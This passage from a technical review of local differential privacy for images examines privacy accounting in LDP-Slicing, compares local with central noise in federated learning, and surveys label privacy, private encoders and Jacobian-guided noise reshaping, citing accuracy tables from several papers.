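Pruning weakens even the guarantee for a single pixel. Because the device subtracts the average of each 2 by 2 block, changing one original pixel changes all four pruned pixels in its block. Cao and colleagues prove that each output pixel, taken alone, satisfies ε-local DP, but their proof starts from the pruned values and treats pruning as a fixed preprocessing step that uses no privacy budget. The server receives all four output pixels, which together can reveal up to four times as much about the original pixel, so the guarantee for that pixel weakens from ε = 20 to ε = 80.

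An example shows that the factor of four is possible. Suppose the device stores pruned values by adding 128 and rounding down, and a pixel with brightness 100 has three neighbours in its block with brightness 102. The pruned values are then 126, 128, 128 and 128. If the first pixel had brightness 104 instead, they would be 129, 127, 127 and 127. In binary, all 32 bits differ between the two cases. If both colour channels change in the same way, all 96 bits of the block differ, and the probability ratio reaches e^(4ε).

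Repeating this pattern across the image produces two pictures that look almost the same but reach the whole-image bound of 20,480. Defining the guarantee for a 2 by 2 block and stating its ε as 80 would repair this, but the total for the whole image would stay the same.

The factor of four also affects the comparison with DCTDP. Cao and colleagues calculate that DCTDP has an ε of up to 94.5 for each original pixel, from 189 coefficients at 0.5 each, and conclude that LDP-Slicing's guarantee at ε = 20 is about five times as strict. With the factor of four included, LDP-Slicing's ε for each original pixel is closer to 80. Its total ε for the whole face is still smaller than DCTDP's, at 250,880 against 1.19 million, but neither method offers meaningful protection at that level.

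### The comparison with DP-SGD

Cao and colleagues report that LDP-Slicing beats DP-SGD on CIFAR-10 at every ε up to 12, and on CIFAR-100 at every ε they tried. Their graphs plot both methods on the same ε scale, although ε covers one pixel for LDP-Slicing and the whole image for DP-SGD. At ε = 12, the budget for a whole image is 12,288 with LDP-Slicing and 12 with DP-SGD.

Cao and colleagues' DP-SGD results also appear weak. De and colleagues reached 81.4% on CIFAR-10 with DP-SGD at ε = 8. If LDP-Slicing's 80.36% is the result for ε = 20, its accuracy at ε = 8 was presumably lower still, which would put it below the best DP-SGD result even if we ignore the difference in units. However, Cao and colleagues used a much stricter δ for DP-SGD than De and colleagues did (10⁻¹⁰ compared with 10⁻⁵), which requires more noise.

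LDP-Slicing lets a user randomize a new picture before sending it for classification, while DP-SGD protects only the training images. Accuracy figures don't capture this advantage.

*Scalable Differentially Private Data Compression via Diffusion and Stochastic Codes* (Flamich, Güner and colleagues, 2026) uses the same CIFAR-10 training procedure and unit of privacy. It addresses the size of noisy files, which compress badly because the random noise takes up space too. The sender and receiver generate the same list of random candidates. The sender then randomly chooses one that suits the picture and transmits only its position in the list. A diffusion model, a network that turns noise into pictures in small steps, makes this fast enough to use.

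The compressed images take up 3% to 11% as much space as images with ordinary Laplace noise and give similar classification accuracy at the same ε. The method therefore saves storage but does not reduce the loss of accuracy. Flamich and colleagues tested ε from 1 to 256 per pixel, or 1,024 to 262,144 for the whole image. Their diffusion model had been trained on the CIFAR-10 training images without privacy, so they had to train and test the classifier on the remaining 10,000 images.

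### Reconstruction and linking tests

Cao and colleagues acknowledge that adding up the privacy budgets of all pixels gives only a weak guarantee for the image. They argue that the sum describes a worst case, and that a person's identity depends on how neighbouring pixels fit together. Independent noise on every bit breaks up contours and textures, so in their view it protects identity much better than one would expect from the sum. As evidence, they present two kinds of attack.

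Cao and colleagues tested three attacks that try to reconstruct the original face. In the first, the attacker knows the algorithm and trains one network to guess the original bits and another to restore the coarse picture that pruning removed. They report that this attack could not produce a recognizable face at medium or low budgets. The second attack is simpler, and the attacker knows only pairs of original and randomized pictures. Its reconstructions were still badly distorted at ε = 58, but it recovered nearly identifiable faces from DCTDP images. The third attack uses a network that generates realistic faces. It recovered some features from other methods' images but not from images randomized with Cao and colleagues' method.

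The DCTDP result shows how much such tests depend on the attacker. Ji and colleagues attacked their own images with a U-Net, a common network for restoring pictures, and found the recovered faces blurred and disrupted. Four years later, Cao and colleagues recovered much clearer faces with the same general type of network and the same average budget of 0.5. A stronger attack may also recover clearer images from LDP-Slicing.

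Simple filters can also improve accuracy on noisy images. Reilly and Fan tested Snow, a method that turns a random share of the pixels grey. With 20% of the pixels grey, iris recognition software matched 10% of the images to the right person. After a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood, it matched 77%. The filter did not change the formal privacy guarantee, which was already very weak, at δ = 0.8.

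In the linking test, the attacker has a randomized picture and an ordinary public photograph, and must decide whether they show the same person. Cao and colleagues trained a network for this and measured its advantage, meaning the number of percentage points by which it beat a coin toss:

| Method | AgeDB-30 | LFW | CALFW | CPLFW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCTDP | 5.65 | 12.58 | 10.92 | 10.36 |
| LDP-Slicing | 0.42 | 4.5 | 3.87 | 1.62 |

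CALFW and CPLFW are versions of LFW with larger differences in age and pose.

These low figures are hard to reconcile with the high recognition accuracy. An attacker who knows the algorithm could randomize the public photograph too and give both pictures to the face recognition network. If the LFW benchmark compares two randomized photographs, as the design implies, the network already performs this task with 99.75% accuracy at ε = 20, so the attacker's advantage would be 49.75 points out of a possible 50. A system that recognizes people this reliably cannot hide who they are from the server that runs it, though it may still hide what they look like.

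Cao and colleagues also derive an upper limit on the linking advantage, ½ · tanh(ε/2). At ε = 20, the limit is 49.9999998 percentage points. In principle it should be even higher, because the attacker sees the whole image and the formula should therefore use the whole-image ε.

The total also matters for ordinary pairs of images. Suppose an attacker has two unrelated CIFAR-10 pictures and wants to know which one a device randomized. If their top brightness bits differ in half of the 1,024 pixels, those bits alone shift the odds by a typical factor of about e^1,465 at ε = 20. Having the exact original makes this task easier than linking two different photographs, but differential privacy is supposed to protect against such attackers too.

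### Accuracy by whole-image budget

The next table converts the main results to whole-image budgets. Each converted budget is an upper bound, derived from either composition or the sensitivity of the whole image. The two values for Fan's method depend on how the software averages cells that extend past the edge of the image.

| Method | Images | Unit of privacy | Stated ε | Whole-image ε | Accuracy | Without noise |
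|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fan's pixelization | MNIST | 16 pixels | 0.1 | 4.9–6.4 | 16.4% | 52.1% (pixelized) |
| Fan's pixelization | MNIST | 16 pixels | 1 | 49–64 | 23.0% | 52.1% (pixelized) |
| Fan's pixelization | faces of 40 people | 16 pixels | 1 | 644–672 | 77.5% | 96.3% (pixelized) |
| PEEP | faces of five people | one eigenface weight | 8 | 1,024 | 79% | 85% |
| LDP-Slicing | CIFAR-10 | one pruned pixel | 20 (probably) | 20,480 | 80.4% | above 95% (Wide-ResNet) |
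| LDP-Slicing | AgeDB-30 | one pruned pixel | 1 | 12,544 | 51.0% | 97.9% |
| LDP-Slicing | AgeDB-30 | one pruned pixel | 20 | 250,880 | 96.7% | 97.9% |
| DCTDP | AgeDB-30 | one frequency coefficient | 0.5 on average | 1.19 million | 94.4% | 95.9% |

On AgeDB-30, at ε = 20 per pixel, LDP-Slicing is 1.2 points less accurate than the same group's network without noise, and at ε = 1 it is about 47 points less accurate. At an average ε of 0.5 per coefficient, DCTDP is 1.5 points less accurate than its own group's network without noise. The two groups trained on different face collections, so the accuracies of the two methods are not directly comparable.

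Only one of these results, Fan's 16.4% accuracy on MNIST, has a whole-image ε below 10. DP-SGD reaches 95.0% on the same digits at ε = 2, or about ε = 4 under the replacement definition that local DP uses. The gap of nearly 80 points overstates the accuracy lost to local noise, because Fan wanted the digits to be unreadable and chose cells that leave only four numbers per picture. For colour photographs, the lowest whole-image ε in any of these papers is 1,024.

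## Adding noise to each participant's gradients

A phone can also keep its photograph and randomize only the gradient used for training. In federated learning, a server sends the current network to many participants, who each train it on their own images and return a gradient or updated parameters. The server averages the results, adjusts the network and begins the next round.

Federated learning alone does not provide differential privacy, because a gradient can reveal a lot about the image used to compute it. In local differential privacy, each participant clips its gradient to a fixed maximum length and adds Gaussian noise before sending it.

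### Noise in every message

This example uses the clinic's DP-SGD settings of 4,096 photographs per step, a network with one million parameters, a clipping length of C = 1 and a noise multiplier of σ = 3. Each photograph now belongs to a different phone, which adds noise with a standard deviation of 3 to each of the million entries of its clipped gradient. The noise in one phone's message has a length of about 3,000, while the clipped gradient has a length of at most 1.

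The server averages 4,096 messages, which divides the length of the noise by √4,096 = 64. A trusted clinic would add the same noise once, to the sum, and divide it by 4,096:

$$\underbrace{\frac{\sigma C\sqrt p}{\sqrt B}=\frac{3{,}000}{64}\approx 47}_{\text{local}}\qquad\qquad \underbrace{\frac{\sigma C\sqrt p}{B}=\frac{3{,}000}{4{,}096}\approx 0.73}_{\text{central}}$$

The local noise is √B = 64 times as long, where B is the number of photographs in the batch.

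Each phone also incurs a greater privacy loss. The server can see who sent each message, so choosing batches at random no longer reduces that loss. Over 2,500 steps, each phone sends about 205 messages, and each one counts in full toward the phone's total privacy loss. By the accounting formula for DP-SGD, the total ε is about 91, compared with roughly 15 for central training under the same replace-one definition.

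To bring ε back to the central value, each phone has to divide its noise by √q, where q is the share of photographs in a batch. With q = 8.2%, σ rises from 3 to 10.5 and the noise in the average has a length of 164. That is 224, or √50,000, times the central noise. The full penalty for gradients is therefore √n, the same as for counting bits.

Each phone could instead use its whole privacy budget on a single message. At ε = 8, the message would need noise with σ ≈ 1.4, and the averaged noise would have a length of 22. But the clinic would run out of phones after 12 steps.

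Adding training steps can therefore increase the error. Auddy, Peng and Paul ran simulations of logistic regression for *Statistical Limits and Efficient Algorithms for Differentially Private Federated Learning* (2026). At a privacy budget equivalent to about ε = 10, the error first fell as they added steps but rose sharply after about 100, because the noise in each step has to grow with the planned number of steps.

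The total privacy loss can stay finite over an unlimited number of rounds if new data keep arriving. In *Local Differential Privacy for Distributed Stochastic Aggregative Optimization with Guaranteed Optimality*, Chen and Wang (2025) study participants who average over all the data they have collected so far. As the collection grows, each data point affects the average less, and the paper's algorithm makes later messages less and less sensitive to any one point. The method relies on a growing collection, so it doesn't help a phone that holds a single photograph.

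### Participants with many images

Most federated studies give each participant hundreds or thousands of images. A participant can then sum its own gradients and add noise once to the total, as a small trusted party would. It can also draw its batches in secret, so sampling again uses less of the privacy budget.

If m participants hold equal shares of the images and ε covers one image, the noise vector in the averaged gradient is √m times as long as in central training. The factor is 2.2 for five participants, 10 for a hundred and 224 for 50,000 phones with one photograph each. The number of participants therefore largely determines how big a gap between local and central training an experiment can show.

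This arrangement suits hospitals, but it hides only a change to one of a participant's images, not the replacement of all of them. If a participant has 500 images and ε = 2.5 for each, the bound for all of them together is ε = 1,250. If all 500 images show the same face, the guarantee for each image does not hide that face.

Protecting a whole participant requires clipping its complete update, computed from all its images, to a fixed length and adding enough noise to hide an update of that length. A trusted server can add this noise once when it averages the updates. Without a trusted server, every participant has to add it, and the penalty again grows with the square root of the number of participants.

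Even a trusted server can do this accurately only if there are many participants. Naseri, Hayes and De Cristofaro (2020), in *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning*, trained a network to classify faces by gender, with the photographs divided among ten participants. With central noise that protected each participant as a whole, accuracy was 57% at ε = 4.7 and 83% at ε = 8.1.

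### The first direct comparison

Naseri and colleagues also compared local and central noise on the same images and networks. The next table shows their results, with δ = 0.00001. EMNIST is similar to MNIST but larger, and its training set here has 240,000 handwritten digits.

| Images | Participants | Rounds | Local DP | Central DP | Without DP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMNIST | 2,400, 24 per round | 300 | 62% at ε = 3 | 78% at ε = 3 | 92% |
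| EMNIST | 2,400, 24 per round | 300 | 82% at ε = 7.5 | 83% at ε = 8 | 92% |
| CIFAR-10 | 100, 10 per round | 300 | 67% at ε = 2.5 | 78% at ε = 2.8 | 84% |
| CIFAR-10 | 100, 10 per round | 300 | 79% at ε = 7 | 82% at ε = 6 | 84% |
| CIFAR-100 | 4 | not stated | 68% at ε = 8.6 | 69% at ε = 5.8 | 82% |

In the EMNIST and CIFAR-10 experiments, one participant in each round tried to plant a hidden fault in the network, which slightly lowered accuracy even without noise. The paper gives two figures for local DP on EMNIST at ε = 3, 62% in one place and 69% in another.

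The accuracy gap is 11 to 16 points at small privacy budgets and nearly disappears at larger ones. But local ε covers one image, while central ε covers a participant's entire set of 100 or 500 images, so Naseri and colleagues warn that equal values of ε don't mean equal privacy. The central method was more accurate even though it protected a larger unit, so comparing the methods on the same unit would probably show a wider gap.

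The local results on CIFAR-10 are also surprisingly good. Naseri and colleagues report 79% accuracy at ε = 7 for participants who each had only 500 images from two classes. Two years later, De and colleagues' best result with a trusted trainer was 81.4% at ε = 8. Naseri and colleagues' pseudocode adds up the privacy budget over the rounds for the central method but not for the local one, although they write that an accountant tracks it. If the local ε covered only one round, that would explain the high accuracy, but the paper leaves this unclear.

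### A larger gap in 2025

*Efficient Full-Stack Private Federated Deep Learning with Post-Quantum Security* (Zhang, Behnia and colleagues, 2025) tested both kinds of noise on five image collections. Five participants took part in all 50 rounds. The tests used a small network for the digits, a ResNet-18 for the two CIFAR collections and a larger network for CHMNIST, a set of tissue images. Each figure is the best of five runs.

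| Images | Without DP | Central, ε = 5 | Local, ε = 5 | Central, ε = 10 | Local, ε = 10 | Central, ε = 20 | Local, ε = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99% | 77% | 71% | 87% | 78% | 98% | 86% |
| EMNIST | 99% | 80% | 77% | 90% | 82% | 98% | 87% |
| CIFAR-10 | 83% | 57% | 17% | 77% | 20% | 81% | 45% |
| CIFAR-100 | 76% | 2% | 1% | 23% | 2% | 63% | 2% |
| CHMNIST | 84% | 52% | 22% | 76% | 23% | 83% | 27% |

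Local noise lowers accuracy by 3 to 12 points on digits. On CIFAR-10 the drop is 36 points even at ε = 20, and on CIFAR-100 the local network is barely better than random guessing at any privacy budget. The central results are not especially strong either, since Abadi and colleagues' method reaches only 95% accuracy on MNIST at ε = 2.

Zhang and colleagues do not say whether the central ε covers an image or a participant, but it probably covers an image. To protect one of only five participants at ε = 20 for 50 rounds, the server would have to add noise with about 1,500 times the norm of the largest permitted update, because it adds noise to each of a ResNet-18's roughly 11 million parameters. A network could hardly reach 81% with that much noise.

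If both methods protect one image, local noise should in theory be √5 ≈ 2.2 times as large as central noise. Central training would add that much noise at ε ≈ 8, so local accuracy at ε = 20 should lie between the central results for ε = 5 and ε = 10. It does on MNIST, EMNIST and CIFAR-100, but it is considerably lower on CIFAR-10 and CHMNIST, so something other than the amount of noise must have reduced accuracy on those two datasets.

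The experiments also show how further rounds use up the privacy budget. At ε = 10, accuracy under central differential privacy fell from 93% after 20 rounds to 87% after 50 on MNIST, and from 33% to 23% on CIFAR-100, but it rose from 73% to 77% on CIFAR-10.

In another test at ε = 10, Zhang and colleagues had ten participants and varied how many took part in each round. Raising the number from three to nine increased central accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 73% to 79% but lowered local accuracy from 23% to 13%. They attribute the drop to the noise that additional participants contribute, but averaging more independent messages reduces noise. A better explanation is that participants who take part three times as often have to add √3 times as much noise to each message, which cancels the benefit of averaging three times as many messages. This would explain why local accuracy didn't improve, but not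 why it fell.

### A result that others could not reproduce

The 2% accuracy on CIFAR-100 contradicts the much higher figure that Yuchen Yang and co-authors reported under local DP in 2023. Their method, PrivateFL, gives each participant a private layer to adapt their images to the shared network. Zhang and colleagues concluded that PrivateFL's gains depend on unusual network designs, and they could not reproduce the accuracy when they adapted the published code to their own standard setup.

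This suggests that the reported result won't carry over to ordinary networks, but it doesn't prove the figure wrong, because the experiment didn't repeat the original exactly. *On Evaluating the Poisoning Robustness of Federated Learning under Local Differential Privacy* (Wang, Tong and colleagues, 2025) provides some further evidence. In its tests on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, PrivateFL reached 63.0% and plain local DP-SGD 63.3%. However, the participants all had similar mixtures of images, and a layer that adapts to each participant may help more when the images differ.

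*Rethinking LoRA for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning in Large Models* (2026) compared central and federated training on CIFAR-100 using LoRA, which trains small add-on matrices instead of all the network's parameters. At ε = 3, with the same clipping length and noise multiplier, accuracy was 76.1% with central training and 45.4% with federated training. A modified version of LoRA reached 77.3% and 56.6%. The modification recovered 11 points in the federated case, so part of the loss came from the training method and was not an unavoidable effect of noise. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of local noise, because federated training differs from central training in other ways too.

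### How local training reaches usable accuracy

The simplest way to preserve accuracy is to use a very large privacy budget. Wang and colleagues needed ε = 85 to reach 63% on CIFAR-10, with 20 participants, about 2,500 images each and 100 rounds. A smaller network reached only 51% at the same ε. On MNIST, ε = 13 was enough for 94.8%. *Strategic Incentivization for Locally Differentially Private Federated Learning* (2025) starts its CIFAR-10 experiments with ten participants at ε = 25.

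A trusted trainer could have added the same amount of noise with a far smaller ε. Wang and colleagues' participants drew batches of about 250 images and used σ = 0.5. Averaging over 20 participants leaves noise of 0.00045 times the clipping length in each entry of the gradient. A central trainer with batches of 5,000 would get the same noise with σ = 2.2, and by the accounting formula its 500 steps would have a total ε of about 5. The difference between 5 and 85 is large because ε rises steeply once σ falls below 2.

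These figures also make Naseri and colleagues' 79% on CIFAR-10 harder to believe. Wang and colleagues used the same local method and type of network with fewer participants, more images per participant and about twelve times the privacy budget, yet their accuracy was 16 percentage points lower.

Another way to reach high accuracy is to state ε for each parameter. *LDP-FL* (2020) introduced a method in which participants randomize the parameters of their trained network directly. The server sets a range for each layer, with centre c and half-width r. For every parameter w in that layer, a participant sends one of two values,

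$$c+r\,\frac{e^{\varepsilon}+1}{e^{\varepsilon}-1}\qquad\text{or}\qquad c-r\,\frac{e^{\varepsilon}+1}{e^{\varepsilon}-1}.$$

It chooses the higher value with probability

$$\frac12+\frac{(w-c)(e^{\varepsilon}-1)}{2r(e^{\varepsilon}+1)},$$

so that the average of many reports is w. This is randomized response adapted to numbers within a range, and it guarantees ε for one parameter in one message.

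In Wang and colleagues' tests, this method reached 78% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 at ε = 2.5, compared with 63% for local DP-SGD at ε = 85. But the 2.5 applies to each of the ResNet-18's roughly 11 million parameters. By simple composition, a single message has a total ε of about 28 million, and 100 rounds bring it to 2.8 billion. Budgets for single pixels have the same problem, though with smaller totals. The original paper notes that the many parameters and rounds weaken privacy, and its method shuffles the parameters to compensate. Shuffling can help only if the server cannot tell which parameters came from the same participant.

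A third way is to relax δ. *Local Layer-wise Differential Privacy in Federated Learning* (2026) reports results on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with a δ of 0.02, one divided by the batch size of 50, alongside an ε between 0.2 and 0.5 that looks very strict. A δ that large would allow an algorithm to publish about 1,000 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images in full.

### Between one trusted party and 50,000 phones

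Auddy and colleagues worked out how the unavoidable error changes as the same data are spread over more participants. They measured privacy by a parameter μ, where detecting a change to one image must be at least as hard as telling a standard bell curve from the same curve shifted by μ. For δ = 0.00001, μ = 1 corresponds to ε ≈ 4.4.

Suppose participant i holds n_i images and the server wants to estimate d parameters θ. Each participant protects every single image against the server. For μ below 1, Auddy and colleagues prove that the worst-case squared error of any such method is at least

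$$\frac{d}{\sum_i \min\left\{C_1 n_i,\; C_2\, n_i^2\mu^2\log(1/\mu)/d\right\}},$$

where C₁ and C₂ are constants. Without privacy, the denominator would simply be proportional to the total number of images. With it, each participant contributes either its actual number of images or a reduced number proportional to n_i²μ²/d, whichever is smaller.

For logistic regression on MNIST, d is about 784. The table gives the effective sample size for μ just under 1 when the 60,000 training images are divided equally, ignoring constants and logarithms.

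| Participants | Images each | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6,000 | 60,000 |
| 100 | 600 | 45,900 |
| 1,000 | 60 | 4,600 |
| 60,000 | 1 | 77 |

Ten hospitals lose almost nothing, while 60,000 phones are left with the equivalent of 77 images, the same number that Duchi and colleagues' bound gives for the fully local model. Between these extremes, the privacy noise starts to dominate the error when each participant has fewer than about d/μ² images. Below that point, a participant with twice as many images contributes four times as much.

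Auddy and colleagues also show that ordinary federated gradient descent comes within logarithmic factors of this limit. With N images divided equally among m participants, its squared error is of order

$$\frac dN+\frac{m\,d^2}{N^2\mu^2},$$

apart from logarithms. The first term is the usual sampling error. The second is the cost of privacy, which is m times as large as for a single trusted party. This matches the factor of √m in the length of the noise.

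Some of the lost accuracy comes from protecting against outsiders more strictly than anyone required. If each of m participants guarantees μ against the server, the guarantee against an outsider who sees only the averaged results is μ/√m. With 100 participants, that is ten times as strict as the guarantee against the server. A central trainer that only has to protect against outsiders could use much less noise.

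The proofs cover models with a single best solution and a well-behaved error around it, such as some forms of logistic regression. The lower bound also assumes that participants use fresh images in every round. The proofs do not cover neural networks, so Auddy and colleagues tested small convolutional networks separately, at μ = 2, which corresponds to ε ≈ 10. Accuracy fell on both MNIST and CIFAR-10 for all four training methods as they divided the same training images among more participants, from 100 to 1,000.

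## Randomizing only labels or short feature vectors

Under local DP, a model can be much more accurate if each phone randomizes something shorter than a photograph or a gradient. For CIFAR-10, the shortest useful item is the label, which has only ten possible values. A phone can also use a neural network to reduce the photograph to a few dozen numbers and randomize those.

### Labels

Ghazi, Golowich and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Learning with Label Differential Privacy*, treat the images as public and protect only the labels. With K classes, a phone reports its true label with probability

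$$\frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{e^{\varepsilon}+K-1}$$

and each wrong label with probability 1/(e^ε + K − 1). The trainer then fits an ordinary network, here a ResNet-18, to the clean images and randomized labels. The table shows its accuracy on CIFAR-10.

| ε | Probability of keeping the true label | Accuracy, one stage | Accuracy, two stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.2% | 60.0% | 63.7% |
| 2 | 45.1% | 82.4% | 86.1% |
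| 4 | 85.8% | 92.6% | 93.4% |
| 8 | 99.7% | 94.7% | 94.5% |
| no noise | 100% | 95.0% | |

At ε = 1, more than three-quarters of the labels are wrong, yet the network classifies 60% of the test images correctly. Of the 5,000 cats in the training set, about 1,160 keep the label "cat", while each of the nine wrong labels goes to about 427. "Cat" is therefore still the most common label among pictures that look like cats. The network can detect which pictures look alike because the images have no added noise.

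When only labels are randomized, the loss in accuracy depends on the number of classes, not the number of pixels. For models whose error has a single lowest point, such as logistic regression, Ghazi and colleagues prove that the excess error with K classes and n training examples is at most of order K/(ε√n), ignoring logarithmic factors. On CIFAR-100 at ε = 3, a phone keeps its true label only 17% of the time, and one-stage training reaches 21% accuracy. At ε = 8, accuracy rises to 73.6%, compared with 76.4% without noise.

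The two-stage version improves accuracy by narrowing the choice of labels. The trainer first collects randomized labels for part of the images and trains a network on them. It then uses this network to guess the labels of the remaining images, and sends each phone the guesses for its image. Suppose the network gives a picture a 50% chance of being a cat, a 40% chance of being a dog, and a combined 10% chance of being in one of the other eight classes. The phone applies randomized response only to "cat" and "dog". If the picture's true label is neither, the phone picks one of the two at random.

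At ε = 1, randomized response on a shortlist of two labels keeps the true label 73% of the time if it is on the list. If the network correctly gives the shortlist a 0.9 probability of containing the true label, the phone reports that label with probability 0.9 × 0.73, or 66%, compared with 23% for randomized response on all ten labels. Ghazi and colleagues prove that, for given network probabilities, no other ε-private method reports the correct label more often than randomized response on the best shortlist. Each phone still reports only once, so the second stage doesn't increase its ε.

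They also tried grouping similar images and using noisy counts of the labels in each group as the first guess. This helped when ε was 0.1 or less, but the method adds noise once to each count, so it needs a trusted party that sees the true labels.

### What label privacy leaves out

The trainer receives every image unaltered. In the mole example, the clinic would get all 50,000 photographs, and only the doctors' verdicts would be protected. Even that protection is limited, because a good classifier can often infer the verdict from the photograph. As with the smoker whose insurance premium rises, differential privacy does not count this inference as a leak.

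Label privacy makes more sense when the trainer already knows everything except the label. Ghazi and colleagues give the example of an advertising company that knows which advertisements a person saw but not what the person bought.

They report accuracies about 20 points above the best DP-SGD results on CIFAR-10 at the time. De and colleagues later raised the DP-SGD result at ε = 8 to 81.4%, which reduces the lead to about 13 points. DP-SGD protects the images as well as the labels, so the remaining lead is partly due to weaker protection.

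### From a photograph to a short vector

To protect the photograph as well, the phone can run an encoder, a network that turns an image into a short vector. The phone then limits the vector to a fixed region and adds enough noise to guarantee privacy for the whole image. The encoder must be trained on public data or trained privately, because otherwise it could reveal its training images.

The gain follows from the nε²/d rule for the effective sample size. By the PrivUnitG formula, at ε = 1, 50,000 reports of full CIFAR-10 images are equivalent to about 2.6 noise-free reports. The equivalent is about 10 for CLIP's 768-number embeddings and about 120 for 64-number vectors. At ε = 8, it rises to about 490 for the embeddings and 5,900 for the 64-number vectors. These figures assume that the phone uses none of its privacy budget to report a label.

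Sen Wang and Morris Chang proposed an early version of this approach in 2020. Their DCAConv extractor produces an image representation with an adjustable number of possible values, and the image's owner randomizes this representation before sending it.

A short feature vector offers little protection without noise. Some services locate a phone using keypoint descriptors, lists of 128 numbers that each describe a small patch of a photograph. Attackers can reconstruct high-quality images from these descriptors. An earlier defence hid each descriptor in a low-dimensional subspace that also contained decoys from a database.

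*LDP-Feat* (Pittaluga and Zhuang, 2023) describes two attacks that break this defence. In the first, an attacker who has the database can identify the decoys, because they lie exactly in the subspace. The attacker then looks for other database entries near the subspace but far from the decoys, and uses them to estimate the real descriptor. The second attack works without the database, by comparing several subspaces that share decoys.

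They replaced the defence with a local randomizer. The phone sends a random set of w descriptors from a list of K candidates, and the set contains the true one with probability

$$\frac{w\,e^{\varepsilon}}{w\,e^{\varepsilon}+K-w}.$$

This is randomized response again, so a longer list of candidates makes the true descriptor less likely to appear in the set. If each of the descriptor's 128 numbers takes eight bits, there are 2^1,024 possible descriptors, and the true one would almost never appear. With 1,000 candidates and w = 1, it would appear 75% of the time at ε = 8 but only 0.3% of the time at ε = 1.

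The guarantee covers one descriptor, so a photograph with 1,000 descriptors at ε = 8 each has a total ε of 8,000. Pittaluga and Zhuang report strong results for finding a camera's location, but unlike classification, that task needs only enough correct matches between two views of the same place, and a geometric check can discard the wrong ones.

### An encoder trained to withstand noise

In *Representation Learning for High-Dimensional Data Collection under Local Differential Privacy*, Mansbridge and colleagues (2020) trained encoders specifically for noisy reports. They assume that the collector already has auxiliary images similar to the ones it wants to collect. These images need no labels. In their main tests, they split each standard dataset into an auxiliary part and a private part.

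The encoder scales down any vector whose absolute values add up to more than a limit l. The absolute differences between any two vectors then add up to at most 2l, so the phone adds Laplace noise of scale 2l/ε to each number. The encoder is trained with the same kind of noise on its outputs, so it learns to place different images far enough apart to remain distinguishable. The phone also randomizes the image's label, and the stated ε covers both.

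The collector uses its auxiliary images again to train a classifier. For each noisy report, it calculates how likely the noise was to turn each auxiliary vector into that report. It then adjusts the classifier so that its predictions for the most likely vectors fit the reported label, allowing for the chance that the phone changed the label.

At ε = 10, the encoder method reaches 75.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Applying PrivUnit to the raw pixels gives 18.9%, and adding Laplace noise to the pixels gives 10.2%, which is no better than guessing. All three have the same whole-image privacy guarantee, but only the encoder method uses auxiliary images.

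### Noisy training data and noisy queries

The 75.9% is for a classifier trained on noisy records and tested on clean photographs. The photographs to be classified may also need protection, for example if a patient sends one to an outside service for a prediction. Mansbridge and colleagues tested the classifier on both clean and noisy photographs. For the noisy ones, the phone used only the image's share of the privacy budget, 70% of the total.

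| ε per training record | CIFAR-10, clean queries | MNIST, clean queries | ε per noisy query | CIFAR-10, noisy queries | MNIST, noisy queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 75.9% | 86.1% | 7 | 45.0% | 42.3% |
| 8 | 75.3% | 82.1% | 5.6 | 37.8% | 37.7% |
| 6 | 73.9% | 72.8% | 4.2 | 27.8% | 31.7% |
| 4 | 43.4% | 61.3% | 2.8 | 15.9% | 20.1% |
| 2 | 17.6% | 35.3% | 1.4 | 10.3% | 10.5% |
| 1 | 15.0% | 16.9% | 0.7 | 10.5% | 10.2% |
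| no noise | 86.3% | 94.9% | no noise | 86.3% | 94.9% |

Noise in queries lowers accuracy much more than noise in the training data. A trainer can average out some of the noise by collecting data from more phones, but a service has to answer each query from a single noisy vector.

The optimality theorem by Ghazi and colleagues also limits accuracy here. With ten equally common classes, no encoder and classifier can classify an ε-private query correctly with probability above e^ε/(e^ε + 9). This limit is 23% at ε = 1 and 45% at ε = 2, the same as the probability of keeping a true label when labels are randomized. It does not apply to clean queries, for which label privacy at ε = 1 reaches 60% accuracy.

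When the clinic can publish its classifier, patients can avoid this loss by running it on their own phones. The photograph then never leaves the phone, and the prediction needs no noise.

### Steering the noise away from what matters

A classifier does not use every direction in a vector equally. With ten classes and a vector of 64 numbers, a linear classifier responds to at most ten independent directions and ignores the other 54. Ha, Schlegel and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian-Guided Anisotropic Noise Reshaping for Enhancing Representation Utility under Local Differential Privacy*, move noise into the directions that matter least. Their method has five steps:

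1. Take a classifier trained on public data and compute its Jacobian at many public examples. The Jacobian is a table of how much each class score changes when each number in the vector changes slightly.
2. Combine these tables to find a set of perpendicular directions, and give each direction i an importance γ_i. If γ_i is zero, moving the vector slightly in that direction does not change the scores.
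3. On the phone, rotate the private vector to line up with these directions. Stretch it along the important ones and shrink it along the others, then clip the result to a fixed size.
4. Add noise with an ordinary local randomizer, which treats all directions alike.
5. Undo the stretching and rotation. This compresses the important directions, and the noise in them shrinks too.

With z for the vector, μ for a fixed centre, ξ for the noise and L for the combined rotation and scaling, the phone sends

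$$\hat z=L\Big(\mathrm{clip}\big(L^{-1}(z-\mu)\big)+\xi\Big)+\mu .$$

Apart from the private vector, the first three steps use only public information, and clipping limits how far apart two vectors can be before noise is added. Step 5 is post-processing. The whole method therefore has the same ε as the randomizer in step 4, and this privacy guarantee covers the whole image.

Stretching one direction leaves less of the clipping limit for the others, so the method has to balance them. Step 5 scales the noise in direction i by a factor s_i. Ha and colleagues choose these factors to minimize the total harm Σγ_i s_i², where γ_i is the importance of direction i, while keeping Σ1/s_i fixed. The solution makes s_i proportional to 1/γ_i^{1/3}, up to a cap for directions that hardly matter. For example, a direction 1,000 times as important as another gets a tenth of the noise.

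Strong clipping helped because it reduced the noise by more than enough to compensate for distorting the vectors. About 90% of the public vectors exceeded the best limit for the CIFAR-10 images, and the best limit for a classifier of MNIST digits was the 30th percentile.

Accuracy depended on choosing the right directions. When Ha and colleagues replaced them with the directions in which the data vary most, accuracy fell to about 10%, no better than guessing.

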